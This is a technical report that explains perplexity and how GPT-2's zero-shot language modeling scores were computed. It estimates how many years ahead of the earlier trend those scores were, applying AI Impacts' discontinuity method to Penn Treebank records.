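# GPT-2's zero-shot language modeling scores, measured in years of earlier progress

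## GPT-2, perplexity and how the zero-shot scores were calculated

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts text, which the American company OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The announcement included a table of its scores on standard tests of text prediction, some of which research groups had competed on for years. GPT-2 beat most of the existing records without any training on the tests' own material. This report estimates how far ahead of the earlier trend those scores were. The scores are in an unfamiliar unit, perplexity, and OpenAI had to convert GPT-2's raw output to calculate them, so this section explains both the unit and the conversion.

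### What perplexity measures

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. To score one, researchers take a text the model has never seen and look up how much probability it gave, at each point, to the word that actually came next. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole text:

P(w₁, …, w_N) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

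For any real passage the product is absurdly small. The blog Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) works the calculation through with GPT-2 itself and gets about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰ for two sentences about unicorns. So in practice people add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and they divide by the number of words so that long and short texts compare. That average is the log loss (many papers call it cross-entropy). Perplexity is its exponential:

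log loss = −(1/N) × [ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln P(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)]

perplexity = e^(log loss)

Take a test text of four words, "She opened the door", and an imaginary model that gave the words these probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| opened | 0.02 | −3.912 |
| the | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| door | 0.25 | −1.386 |

The logarithms add up to −8.294. Dividing by four and dropping the minus sign gives a log loss of 2.07, and the perplexity is 7.95. On average, the model's uncertainty was about the same as in guessing the roll of a fair eight-sided die. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices at each step. The example fits that description, since the inverse probabilities are 10, 50, 2 and 4, and the fourth root of their product, 4,000, is 7.95.

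A model that predicted every word correctly with complete certainty would have a perplexity of 1, and one that gave every word in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary. If a model gives zero probability to even one word that appears in the text, its perplexity is infinite, however good its other predictions are. Milder mistakes also raise perplexity. If the imaginary model had given "door" a probability of 0.0025 instead of 0.25, its perplexity would have risen from 8 to about 25.

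Nobody expects a model to reach a perplexity of 1 on English, because part of any text is unpredictable. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling*, an explainer from October 2019, points out that a model's loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text, which researchers can only estimate. It is therefore hard to tell how close a perplexity of 20 is to the best possible score, and the number is useful mainly for comparison with other scores on the same text.

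Log loss and perplexity always rank two models the same way, but the size of the gap between them depends on the measure. A fall in perplexity from 80 to 40 is four times as large as a fall from 20 to 10, but both lower log loss by 0.69. The choice of measure therefore matters a good deal when calculating how fast records fell. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) still describe perplexity as widely used and fairly straightforward to compare within one language.

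### Practice before 2019, and what OpenAI did instead

Language modeling benchmarks used to include a large training text, a smaller text for tuning, and a held-out test text from the same source. WikiText, made from Wikipedia articles, is typical. Merity (2019), who created the dataset, recalls it with little fondness in *Single Headed Attention RNN*. Its makers split the articles at spaces and punctuation and replaced every word that occurred fewer than three times with a placeholder for unknown words. The larger version, WikiText-103, had a fixed vocabulary of 267,735 words. To compete for the record, a group trained its model on the training text, adjusted the settings, and reported perplexity on the test text.

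A model trained on the benchmark's own training text has already learned Wikipedia's tone, the benchmark's odd spacing and roughly how often the placeholder for rare words appears. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper OpenAI released with GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues grant that this approach "has served well to make progress on narrow experts", but they wanted a generalist.

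The team built GPT-2's training text, WebText, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (Reddit's tally of upvotes), which they took as a simple sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. This gave them 45 million links, none from after December 2017. After extracting the text, removing duplicates and cleaning up, they had slightly more than 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes. They also removed every Wikipedia page, because many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia and including it would have made the results harder to interpret. GPT-2 was therefore tested on WikiText without having trained on Wikipedia itself, though other sites quote Wikipedia.

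GPT-2 is a Transformer, a neural network design from 2017 in which each prediction can draw on everything earlier in a fixed window. It is the largest of four sizes the team trained, with 48 layers, about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a window of 1,024 units of text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it has more than ten times the parameters of its predecessor, GPT, and was trained on more than ten times the data. It was trained only to predict what comes next. Radford and colleagues even chose the learning rate, a training setting, by performance on a held-out 5% of WebText, where groups would normally tune it on a benchmark's own validation text.

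OpenAI called the resulting scores "zero-shot" because GPT-2 was tested on each benchmark without being trained on it. The models it was compared with had been trained on each benchmark's own training text. But for the smallest benchmarks, that text was only one or two million words long, far less than GPT-2 was trained on.

### From sub-word pieces to a score per word

GPT-2 predicts pieces of text, not necessarily whole words, from a fixed list of 50,257. Byte pair encoding builds this list from the 256 possible byte values by repeatedly merging neighbors that often occur together. Radford and colleagues blocked merges between letters and punctuation because the list otherwise filled up with entries such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". Most common words are a single piece, and rarer ones are split into several. In Skeptric's printout, "unicorns" appears as "unic" plus "orns", and "Andes"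 as "And" plus "es".

Because its pieces can spell anything, GPT-2 can assign a probability to any string of characters, whatever the formatting. A model with a closed list of words can't do this for text containing a word outside the list. OpenAI could therefore run GPT-2 on any benchmark, but its scores were harder to compare with the existing records, which were perplexities per word rather than per piece.

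Radford and colleagues deal with this in a sentence or two. They compute the log probability of the whole dataset and divide by the number of "canonical units", meaning whichever unit the benchmark itself counts in: words for some, characters or bytes for others. A fuller account of the same procedure appeared later that year in *Megatron-LM* (2019), which describes a model of the same general kind with 8.3 billion parameters. For WikiText-103 the steps are these:

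1. Count the words in the test text as the benchmark's makers distribute it. There are 245,566.
2. Tidy the formatting and cut the text into sub-word pieces. There are 270,329.
3. Run the model over the pieces and record the logarithm of the probability it gave each one. The window holds 1,024 pieces and moves forward 32 at a time, with only the newest 32 scored, so that nearly every prediction has close to a full window of text behind it.
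4. Add up the logarithms and change the sign.
5. Divide by 245,566, the number of words, and take the exponential.

The perplexity depends on whether the last step divides by the number of words or the number of pieces. If the model reads "opened" in "She opened the door" as two pieces, it might give "open" a probability of 0.04 and then "ed" a probability of 0.5. The whole word still gets 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, and the sentence still gets one chance in 4,000. But dividing the same total by five pieces instead of four words gives a perplexity of 5.25 instead of 7.95, even though the prediction is no better. In the unicorn passage, GPT-2 gave "unic" a probability of 0.04% at its first appearance and the "orns" after it 99.96%. The second piece is almost certain once the model has seen the first, so counting it as a separate prediction lowers the perplexity.

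Calculating perplexity per piece instead of per word changes real scores a lot. GPT-2's published perplexity on WikiText-103 is 17.48 per word, a log loss of 2.861. The total log loss over 245,566 words is about 702,600. Dividing that total by 270,329 pieces instead gives a perplexity of 13.45. This assumes that GPT-2 splits the text into about as many pieces as Megatron-LM does. It should, because *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) puts GPT-2's pieces at about 1.1 per word in WebText, and the counts above give 1.10. The previous record was 18.3. Comparing 13.45 with that record would make GPT-2's lead in log loss look nearly seven times as large as it was, which would translate into nearly seven times as many years at any fixed rate of progress.

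Converting between the two is easy enough if one knows the counts:

perplexity per word = (perplexity per piece)^(pieces ÷ words)

The exponent depends on both the text and the model's list of pieces. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) counts about 1.70 pieces per word when the Llama model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, processes PG-19, a benchmark of old books. It also cites 1.45 for another tokenizer on the same text. A perplexity of 10 per piece would be about 50 per word with the first tokenizer and 28 with the second. This is why *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), whose own formula divides by the number of pieces, warns that perplexities are hard to compare across models that cut up text differently.

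Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for widely used software, makes this mistake. It runs the second-largest GPT-2 on WikiText-2, gets a perplexity of 19.44, and calls this about the same as the 19.93 in OpenAI's paper. But as Skeptric points out, 19.44 is per piece and 19.93 is per word. At 1.1 pieces per word, 19.44 per piece is roughly 26 per word. The two figures seem to match by accident. Hugging Face's run keeps the benchmark's formatting and doesn't overlap its windows, both of which raise perplexity, while measuring per piece lowers it. When each window shares half its length with the one before, Hugging Face's figure falls from 19.44 to 16.44.

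Choices like these make OpenAI's exact numbers hard to reproduce, especially because the company did not release its evaluation code. When Skeptric tried to reproduce the score on enwik8, a 100-megabyte sample of Wikipedia scored in bits per byte, it got 1.02 with randomly placed windows and 0.97 with heavily overlapping ones, compared with 0.93 in the paper. These results are close enough to suggest that OpenAI followed its published procedure on running text. Skeptric's result on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, was much further from the paper's.

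### Is the per-word score a fair one?

Dividing by the number of words makes scores comparable across models, because every model assigns a probability to the same sentence, however it splits the text. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) explains this and adds a small qualification. A sub-word model also gives some probability to ways of splitting a word that its tokenizer never produces, such as "un" plus "icorns", and the standard calculation leaves that probability out. It should count towards GPT-2's score, so the reported perplexity is, if anything, slightly too high.

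Merity thinks the bias instead favors sub-word models. During scoring, a sub-word model is given the correct first piece of a word before it predicts the second, which he compares to guessing a password one letter at a time with a hint after each try. His example is "specialized" and "specialised", which occur 1,091 and 430 times in the WikiText training text. A word-level model has to choose between them in a single prediction, while a sub-word model can predict most of the word first and then choose only between the z and the s.

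This doesn't quite work as arithmetic. The sub-word model still has to predict the z, at odds of about 72 to 28, and the product of the probabilities of the pieces equals the probability that a word-level model with the same knowledge would give the whole word. Splitting words lowers the perplexity only if one divides by the number of pieces, which OpenAI did not do. Merity's argument about what models learn is stronger. A model with a vocabulary of 267,735 words gets little practice at predicting a rare name, while a model that works in pieces can copy the name from earlier in the article once it has recognized the opening. The size of this advantage is unknown because Merity withdrew the experiment that might have measured it after finding that he had got the normalization wrong.

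*Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) takes the stricter position that the tokenizer is part of the model and that per-word scores can be compared only between models that share a tokenizer. That seems right when testing whether a new network design beats an old one. But the question about GPT-2 is how well the best available system predicted a given text, so a better way of splitting up words counts as part of the progress.

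### Cleaning up the benchmark text

The makers of the benchmarks separated punctuation from words and split contractions, so a sentence might read "the firm did n't comment , she said ." Models trained on this text learned its conventions. GPT-2 had learned from normal web pages and would have predicted the extra spaces poorly. It would have predicted the placeholder for unknown words even worse, since that string appeared only 26 times in WebText's 40 billion bytes.

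OpenAI addressed this with what its paper calls invertible de-tokenizers, which are sets of rules that turn the example above back into "the firm didn't comment, she said." The rules are invertible because they can also run backward and restore the benchmark's version exactly. Each original text therefore corresponds to one cleaned text, so the probability of the cleaned version can be used as the probability of the original. The word count still comes from the original, at least in *Megatron-LM*, which uses the same method. These rules can't recover the words that the placeholder replaced.

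Radford and colleagues call the de-tokenizers "a simple form of domain adaptation". Adapting a model to a new kind of text usually means training it further, but here someone looked at how the benchmarks format their sentences and wrote rules that change the text to suit the model. The scores are therefore zero-shot in the sense that none of the network's weights changed, though the rules do rely on a little human knowledge of each benchmark. This help seems mild, because the rules remove a handicap that task-trained models never had and carry no information about which words come next.

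The clean-up lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, which probably gave it the record on WikiText-103. It beat the previous best score there by only 0.8 points, so if even the low end of the range applies, GPT-2 would have scored about 20 without the clean-up and missed the record. On Penn Treebank, a much older collection of newspaper text, it led by more than 10 points and would have kept the record even with a 5-point loss.

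### Seven records out of eight

Scored this way, GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of the eight language modeling datasets OpenAI tried. It lost badly on the eighth, the One Billion Word Benchmark. The benchmark's makers had shuffled its sentences, which removed the long stretches of context that GPT-2 uses.

Counting GPT-2's seven records hides how much they differ in size. GPT-2 lowered the previous best perplexity by less than a point on WikiText-103 and by more than half on WikiText-2. How surprising each gain should have been depends on how quickly scores were already falling. The field might have made some of these gains by the following summer anyway, while others might have taken a decade. There seems to be no published study that estimates these times for GPT-2, so the estimates in years that follow are new calculations from the published scores.

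## How an advance is converted into years of progress

The method for these estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. The group wanted to know how often a technology leaps far ahead of its trend, because such a leap in AI could be surprising and dangerous. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers subjects as different as ship sizes, explosives and chess programs. To compare jumps across these subjects, the group measures each one in years of progress at the previous rate.

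### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2019. The researchers first list the best results known at each date, using figures they are confident of. If a record might have been anything from 10 to 12, they enter 10. If they know only that progress happened between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015.

The researchers then decide whether the trend before the new result looks linear or exponential, and choose a rate window, the stretch of earlier results used to calculate the previous rate of progress. The window ends at the last record before the new result but need not go back to the first. If a trend was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterward, they might compare a 1992 result only with progress since 1967. They calculate the average rate between the first and last points in the window, rather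 than fitting a line through the points in between.

previous rate = (last record − first record in window) ÷ years between them

discontinuity size = (new result − last record) ÷ previous rate − years since last record

The same formulas work for perplexity, where lower is better, because both differences are negative and the signs cancel. For an exponential trend, the formulas use the logarithm of each score.

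In AI Impacts' example, the last record is 600 units, progress has been running at 2 units a year, and five years later a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of that subtraction, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress all at once doesn't count as a discontinuity.

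The example treats the trend as linear. If the rate of 2 units a year reflects a rise from 500 to 600 over 50 years, an exponential trend would give 74 years instead of 95.

### What counts as a discontinuity, and how often they occur

AI Impacts calls an advance of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and one of 100 years or more a large one. It doesn't test a result that has fewer than two earlier data points, because there is no earlier rate to compare it with. It also excludes a metric's first step up from zero. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a new scooter brand, whose first scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of scooters of that brand.

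Two earlier data points are enough to calculate a rate of progress, but not enough to make it reliable. The formula puts two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but AI Impacts suspects this is because it doesn't know about the machines that came before them. A researcher therefore also judges whether each jump clearly departs from an established trend. If it does, the discontinuity is called "robust". *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that a departure is less surprising when the trend was noisy, short, sparse or inconsistent.

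When a trend seems to speed up, the researchers keep the old rate as their best guess about the future after one jump. After two jumps in a row, they start a new trend at the third point. Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at low temperatures, show how much the choice of rate can matter. A compound discovered in 1986 was 26 years ahead of the trend in maximum working temperature, and another in 1987 was 140 years ahead. The old rate was 0.41 kelvin a year, so the second jump was about 58 kelvin. At the rate that followed, 5.7 kelvin a year, the same jump would have counted as only about nine years of progress. A single surprising result such as GPT-2's therefore has to be measured against the old trend, even if it turns out to be the start of a faster one.

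AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred years or more. The researchers found 88 discontinuities but judged only 20 of them robust. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust. One was the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per weight of explosive. Such discontinuities made up 1.4% of new data points and appeared in 32% of trends.

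These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and it warns that the figures are at best a loose upper bound. A blog post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, tries to avoid this selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judging each one mostly from its Wikipedia entry. Its author found big discontinuities in 12 of them and guessed that a third of those would pass as large and robust, which is 8% of the technologies. This figure is rough because it depends on one person's reading and a guess, but it suggests that how the trends are selected matters.

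None of the 21 case studies is about language modeling. Two are about AI, one on image recognition and one on chess, and AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in either. It has acknowledged that it did not look especially closely at other AI progress.

### Three choices that change the answer

The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on choices about which researchers can reasonably disagree. Suppose the record perplexity on an imaginary benchmark was 100 in January 2014, 70 in January 2016, 60 in January 2017 and 56 in January 2018. In January 2019 a new model scores 40.

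Perplexity fell by 44 points in the four years from 2014, or 11 points a year. At that rate, GPT-2's 16-point improvement equals 1.45 years of progress, and subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of about half a year. If the earlier rate is instead measured from 2017, it is only 4 points a year, so the same improvement equals four years of progress and the discontinuity is three years.

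The second choice is between perplexity and log loss. With the window starting in 2014, GPT-2's advance equals 1.3 years of earlier progress on log loss and half a year on perplexity. As long as perplexity has been falling, log loss always gives the larger answer, because a one-point drop in perplexity is a bigger proportional improvement at 50 than at 90, and the new result is always at the low end. When the shape of a trend is unclear, AI Impacts tends to treat it as exponential, which for perplexity means using log loss.

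The conversion also depends on which earlier results count as records. Suppose another group had reached 48 in July 2018 with dynamic evaluation, which lets a model keep adjusting its weights on the test text it has already processed. Some researchers would count that as the record, and others would put it in a separate category. Counting it makes the new model's lead smaller and the earlier rate of progress faster.

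| Start of rate window | Perplexity | Log loss | Perplexity, with the July 2018 result | Log loss, with the July 2018 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.5 years | 1.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.6 years |
| 2016 | 1.3 years | 2.0 years | 0.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 2017 | 3.0 years | 3.9 years | 0.5 years | 0.7 years |

The largest answer is about twenty times the smallest, even though the new model's score is 40 in every case. AI Impacts' rule for a new, faster trend doesn't determine which row to use here, because progress on this benchmark was slowing.

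In real data too, the number of years an advance is worth depends heavily on the trend used for comparison. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, there is no jump of ten years or more if one treats the whole history of the record as a single linear trend. If one splits it into several trends, there are four such jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Around the arrival of jet-powered cars, the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, so a gain of 50 miles per hour would be worth 28 years at the earlier rate and less than four months at the later one.

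The shape of the curve can matter even more. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. Grace notes that the sizes of British warships, used in place of missing data on ships in general, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead. Similarly, in Nuño Sempere's independent study, *Discontinuous Progress*, whether the first cosmonaut was a discontinuity in the travel data depended on the model he used to extrapolate.

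### AlexNet, the nearest precedent

AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition, an annual contest in labeling photographs, by a margin that helped turn the field toward neural networks. It is the closest case to GPT-2 in AI Impacts' collection because it was a well-known AI result on a benchmark with a short history. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives 28.2% as the best error rate in the first contest, in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists 25.8% for the 2011 winner and 16.4% for AlexNet.

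Error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points, or 3.9 years of progress at that rate, and one year had passed, so the discontinuity is about three years. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* argues that raw error is probably the wrong scale, because going from 50% to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%. It suggests using the logarithm of the error rate, which gives four years, or the reciprocal, which gives six. Two earlier data points are too few to show which scale is right.

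The choice of result matters here too. AlexNet's team also submitted a version trained on extra ImageNet data, which had an error rate of 15.3%. The table shows the calculation for both versions and the error rate that a 2012 entry would have needed for a ten-year discontinuity.

| Scale | AlexNet, 16.4% error | With extra data, 15.3% error | Error rate needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error rate | 2.9 years | 3.4 years | Below zero |
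| Logarithm of error rate | 4.1 years | 4.9 years | 9.7% |
| Reciprocal of error rate | 5.7 years | 7.1 years | 13.3% |

AI Impacts correctly found that AlexNet was not a ten-year discontinuity, but no result measured by raw error could have been one. Even a program that labeled every image correctly would have been only 9.75 years ahead.

The answer also depends heavily on how well a single team did in 2011. If that year's best error rate had been one point higher, at 26.8%, AlexNet would have been 6.4 years ahead on the raw scale. If it had been one point lower, the figure would have been 1.5 years.

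### What a short history does to the ten-year threshold

ImageNet is an extreme case of something that affects every young benchmark. Call the length of the rate window T years, the total progress within it P, and the age of the last record d years. The previous rate is P ÷ T, so a new advance of size A gives:

discontinuity size = (A ÷ P) × T − d

For this to reach ten years, A has to be at least (10 + d) ÷ T times P. In other words, the shorter the history, the more a single result has to outdo everything in it. If the last record is one year old, the requirement is as follows:

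| Length of rate window | Advance needed for ten years, as a multiple of all progress in the window |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 |
| 2 years | 5.5 |
| 4 years | 2.75 |
| 10 years | 1.1 |
| 50 years | 0.22 |
| 200 years | 0.055 |

After two centuries of steady growth, a shipbuilder could produce a ten-year discontinuity by adding about 6% to the growth so far. To do the same on a four-year-old benchmark, a language model would have to make nearly three times as much progress in one step as the whole field had made since the window began.

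A ten-year discontinuity is sometimes impossible. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so on the imaginary benchmark above, with the window starting in 2014, even a perfect model would be only four years ahead on the perplexity scale. A ten-year discontinuity is possible in principle on log loss, but the new model would need a perplexity of about 11, compared with the previous record of 56.

### Would a smaller threshold be better?

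A fixed threshold in years is useful for comparing technologies as different as ships and bridges, but ten years is an enormous amount of progress in a field that moves quickly. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* gives the example of someone suddenly spending a trillion dollars on an AI project when the largest projects cost about a hundred million. At the rate the computing power used in AI had been growing, that ten-thousandfold jump would be worth slightly less than four years of progress, so it might not count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' method.

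AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* makes an exception for a jump well below the group's threshold. The rating of the best chess program jumped four years ahead of its trend in 2008, and the group called this notable because progress had otherwise been so regular. Part of the jump came from the rating association's switch to faster computers. The comparison with language modeling is limited, because the chess ratings run from 1984 to 2018, long enough to show that a four-year jump was unusual, while a benchmark with three or four records can't show that.

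An alternative is to set the threshold at the length of the rate window itself. If a benchmark is four years old and its last record is one year old, a four-year discontinuity requires an advance 1.25 times as large as all the progress in the window. This threshold seems easier to justify than ten years, since a result that more than doubles a field's recorded progress is remarkable on any timescale. But it is also easier to reach by accident when the rate is based on two or three results, so more depends on the judgment about robustness.

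Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, compare an improvement with the usual size of improvements instead of converting it into years. They collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks and found that improvements tend to shrink as records accumulate. They estimate that the fourth improvement on a benchmark is typically less than half the size of the first, and that at most about one improvement in fifty is ten times the expected size. On their scale, the logarithm of the odds of an error, AlexNet's improvement was about four times the typical second improvement. Their figures imply that roughly one improvement in ten is that large. The comparison doesn't apply directly to perplexity, because they included only measures that run from 0 to 100%.

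More recent work on short records of AI progress uses statistical tests instead of a fixed threshold. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how efficiently AI models use computing power in research experiments, compares a single trend line with two lines split at each possible break, with at least three models on each side. Efficiency doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every 3 months afterward (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months). In simulations, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many benchmarks, could detect a doubling in the pace of progress about three months after it began. Both tests look for a lasting change in the rate and need results from after the change, so they could not have shown on the day of GPT-2's release how far ahead of trend it was.

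AI Impacts' formula is still usable for a benchmark with about four years of records, but its labels are a poor guide to how surprising a result was. A twelve-year lead might mean little if the previous rate came from two papers with nearly the same score, while a four-year lead would be impressive if the earlier records had fallen at a steady pace.

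## Penn Treebank: between one and nine years, depending on the period used

Researchers had competed on Penn Treebank for years before GPT-2, so the earlier rate of progress is easier to measure there than on newer benchmarks. The text comes from Wall Street Journal articles. According to NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a web page that tracks benchmark scores, the standard version has 929,000 words for training, 73,000 for tuning and 82,000 for testing. Its makers put everything in lower case, replaced numbers with the letter N and removed punctuation. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced the rest with a marker. *FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) puts the share of replaced words at 4.8%.

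### Why regularization drove progress

The training text is so small that a large network can memorize it without getting better at predicting new articles. This is called overfitting, and techniques that counter it are called regularization.

Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, showed how much regularization mattered on Penn Treebank. They used an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Without regularization, larger LSTMs overfitted, so their best one had only 200 units in each of its two layers. Its perplexity was 114.5. With dropout, a regularization technique, they trained one with 1,500 units per layer to a perplexity of 78.4. That network had 66 million parameters, about 70 for every word of training text.

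Three years later, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) reached a perplexity of 57.3 with only 24 million parameters. Removing only its most important technique, a form of regularization, raised perplexity to 68.9. Enlarging the network's word vectors instead, which brought it to 43 million parameters, raised perplexity to 65.6.

Most of the earlier progress therefore came from learning more from the same 929,000 words. By contrast, Radford and colleagues report that even the largest GPT-2 model still underfitted its 40 gigabytes of web text, meaning it had not yet learned all it could from them. The earlier rate is a reasonable guide to what models trained on Penn Treebank would have scored next, but GPT-2's gain came from training on far more text.

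### The records before GPT-2

The table lists the main results for single models, rather than averages of several, and the date each score appeared. It leaves out several smaller improvements from 2016 and 2017.

| Date | What was new | Perplexity | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Dropout between layers | 78.4 | 4.362 |
| December 2015 | Dropout in the memory as well | 73.4 | 4.296 |
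| November 2016 | Network designed by automated search | 62.4 | 4.134 |
| July 2017 | Automated tuning of settings | 58.3 | 4.066 |
| August 2017 | AWD-LSTM with a cache | 52.8 | 3.967 |
| September 2017 | AWD-LSTM with dynamic evaluation | 51.1 | 3.934 |
| November 2017 | Mixture of softmaxes, with dynamic evaluation | 47.69 | 3.865 |
| May 2018 | Layer-by-layer training, added to the November 2017 model | 46.34 | 3.836 |
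| September 2018 | FRAGE, added to the November 2017 model | 46.54 | 3.840 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, zero-shot | 35.76 | 3.577 |

Dropout switches off a random share of the signals inside a network during training, so the network can't depend on any one of them. Zaremba and colleagues applied it only to signals passing between layers, because disturbing the LSTM's memory at every word would have made it hard to store anything for long. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) extended dropout to the memory by keeping the same random pattern from one word to the next. The next two entries in the table are Zoph and Le's automated search for a network design and a more conventional LSTM whose settings Melis and colleagues tuned by automatic search.

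Merity and colleagues built the AWD-LSTM. During training, they switched off some of the connections that carry memory from word to word, and they averaged the weights from the later part of training to get the final weights. The network scored 57.3 alone and 52.8 with a cache, which makes a word more likely if it recently appeared in a similar context.

Dynamic evaluation also exploits repetition in the test text. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017), Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues cut the text into five-word segments. The model predicts one segment, takes a small training step on it, and moves to the next. Each update also pulls the weights slightly back toward their original values. The score is legitimate because the model learns only from words it has already predicted. The technique lowered the perplexity of the team's own copy of the AWD-LSTM from 57.7 to 51.1.

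The last stage of a language model, called a softmax, turns the network's output into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, argued that a single softmax working from a few hundred numbers can't capture all the ways the next word depends on context. Their model takes a weighted average of several softmaxes. It scored 54.44 with fixed weights and 47.69 with dynamic evaluation.

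Gong and colleagues started from that model. They had noticed that networks tend to represent rare words very differently from common ones, even when the meanings are close. To counter this, they trained a second network to tell rare words from common ones by their representations, and trained the language model to make that harder. This lowered perplexity by 1.15 points to 46.54, the figure listed as the previous record in OpenAI's paper.

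### How many years ahead?

Zaremba and colleagues posted their result on 8 September 2014, and Gong and colleagues posted theirs on 18 September 2018, 4.03 years later. GPT-2 followed after another 0.41 years. On perplexity, the calculation is:

previous rate = (78.4 − 46.54) ÷ 4.03 = 7.91 points a year

GPT-2's advance = 46.54 − 35.76 = 10.78 points

discontinuity size = 10.78 ÷ 7.91 − 0.41 = 1.0 year

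On log loss, it is:

previous rate = (4.362 − 3.840) ÷ 4.03 = 0.130 a year

GPT-2's advance = 3.840 − 3.577 = 0.263

discontinuity size = 0.263 ÷ 0.130 − 0.41 = 1.6 years

If the rate window instead begins with the mixture of softmaxes on 10 November 2017, it lasts 0.85 years. Perplexity fell by 1.15 points in that window, or 1.35 points a year. At that rate, GPT-2's advance equals 8.0 years of progress, and subtracting 0.41 years leaves a discontinuity of 7.6 years. On log loss, the rate is 0.0286 a year, the advance equals 9.2 years, and the discontinuity is 8.8 years.

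The two periods give different estimates because progress was uneven. Perplexity fell by about 7 points a year from September 2014 to November 2016 and by nearly 15 points over the following year, then almost stopped falling. The slow recent rate would be the right one to use if the methods of 2017 were exhausted, as the benchmark could have suggested in early 2019. But ten months is a short time to establish that, and the whole estimate depends on the difference between two scores.

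Random variation between training runs could account for a good part of that gap. *Entropy-SGD* (2016) reports a score of 78.6 for a retrained version of Zaremba and colleagues' network, with a spread of 0.26 points either way. The later models may have varied less. But if Gong and colleagues' score had been 0.26 points better, the 7.6 years would have been 6.0. If it had been 0.26 points worse, they would have been 10.2, and GPT-2 would have passed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

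### A record with the wrong date

OpenCodePapers, a website that lists benchmark results by date, lists a perplexity of 46.34 under 29 August 2017. The method, GL-LWGC, trains a network one layer at a time and limits how far each layer can change in a single step. If this score really dated from August 2017, neither 47.69 nor 46.54 would have been a record, and the field would have made no progress in the year and a half before GPT-2. GPT-2's lead in years would then be undefined, because the formula divides by the rate of progress, which would be zero.

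The date is wrong, however, because OpenCodePapers has paired the date of the paper's first version with the score from a later revision. The first version, *Gradual Learning of Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (Aharoni, Rattner and Permuter, 2017), was posted that August and reported 61.7, which is also the figure Krause and colleagues list for it. The 46.34 comes from a revision posted on 21 May 2018 under the title *Gradual Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks*. The revised model builds on the mixture of softmaxes, which Yang and colleagues did not publish until November 2017.

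The 65.4 that the site lists for *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016) under July 2016 probably has the same fault, since the passage reporting it mentions Zoph and Le's better result from that November. The table above therefore omits this score.

The score of 46.34 changes the calculation even with its date corrected. It is lower than Gong and colleagues' score and came four months earlier, so it was the record that GPT-2 broke. OpenAI's paper does not mention it. OpenAI may have missed it because Gong and colleagues leave it out of their comparison. The next table gives GPT-2's lead in years over each of the two scores.

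| Start of rate window | Against 46.54, perplexity | Against 46.54, log loss | Against 46.34, perplexity | Against 46.34, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| November 2016 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| November 2017 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

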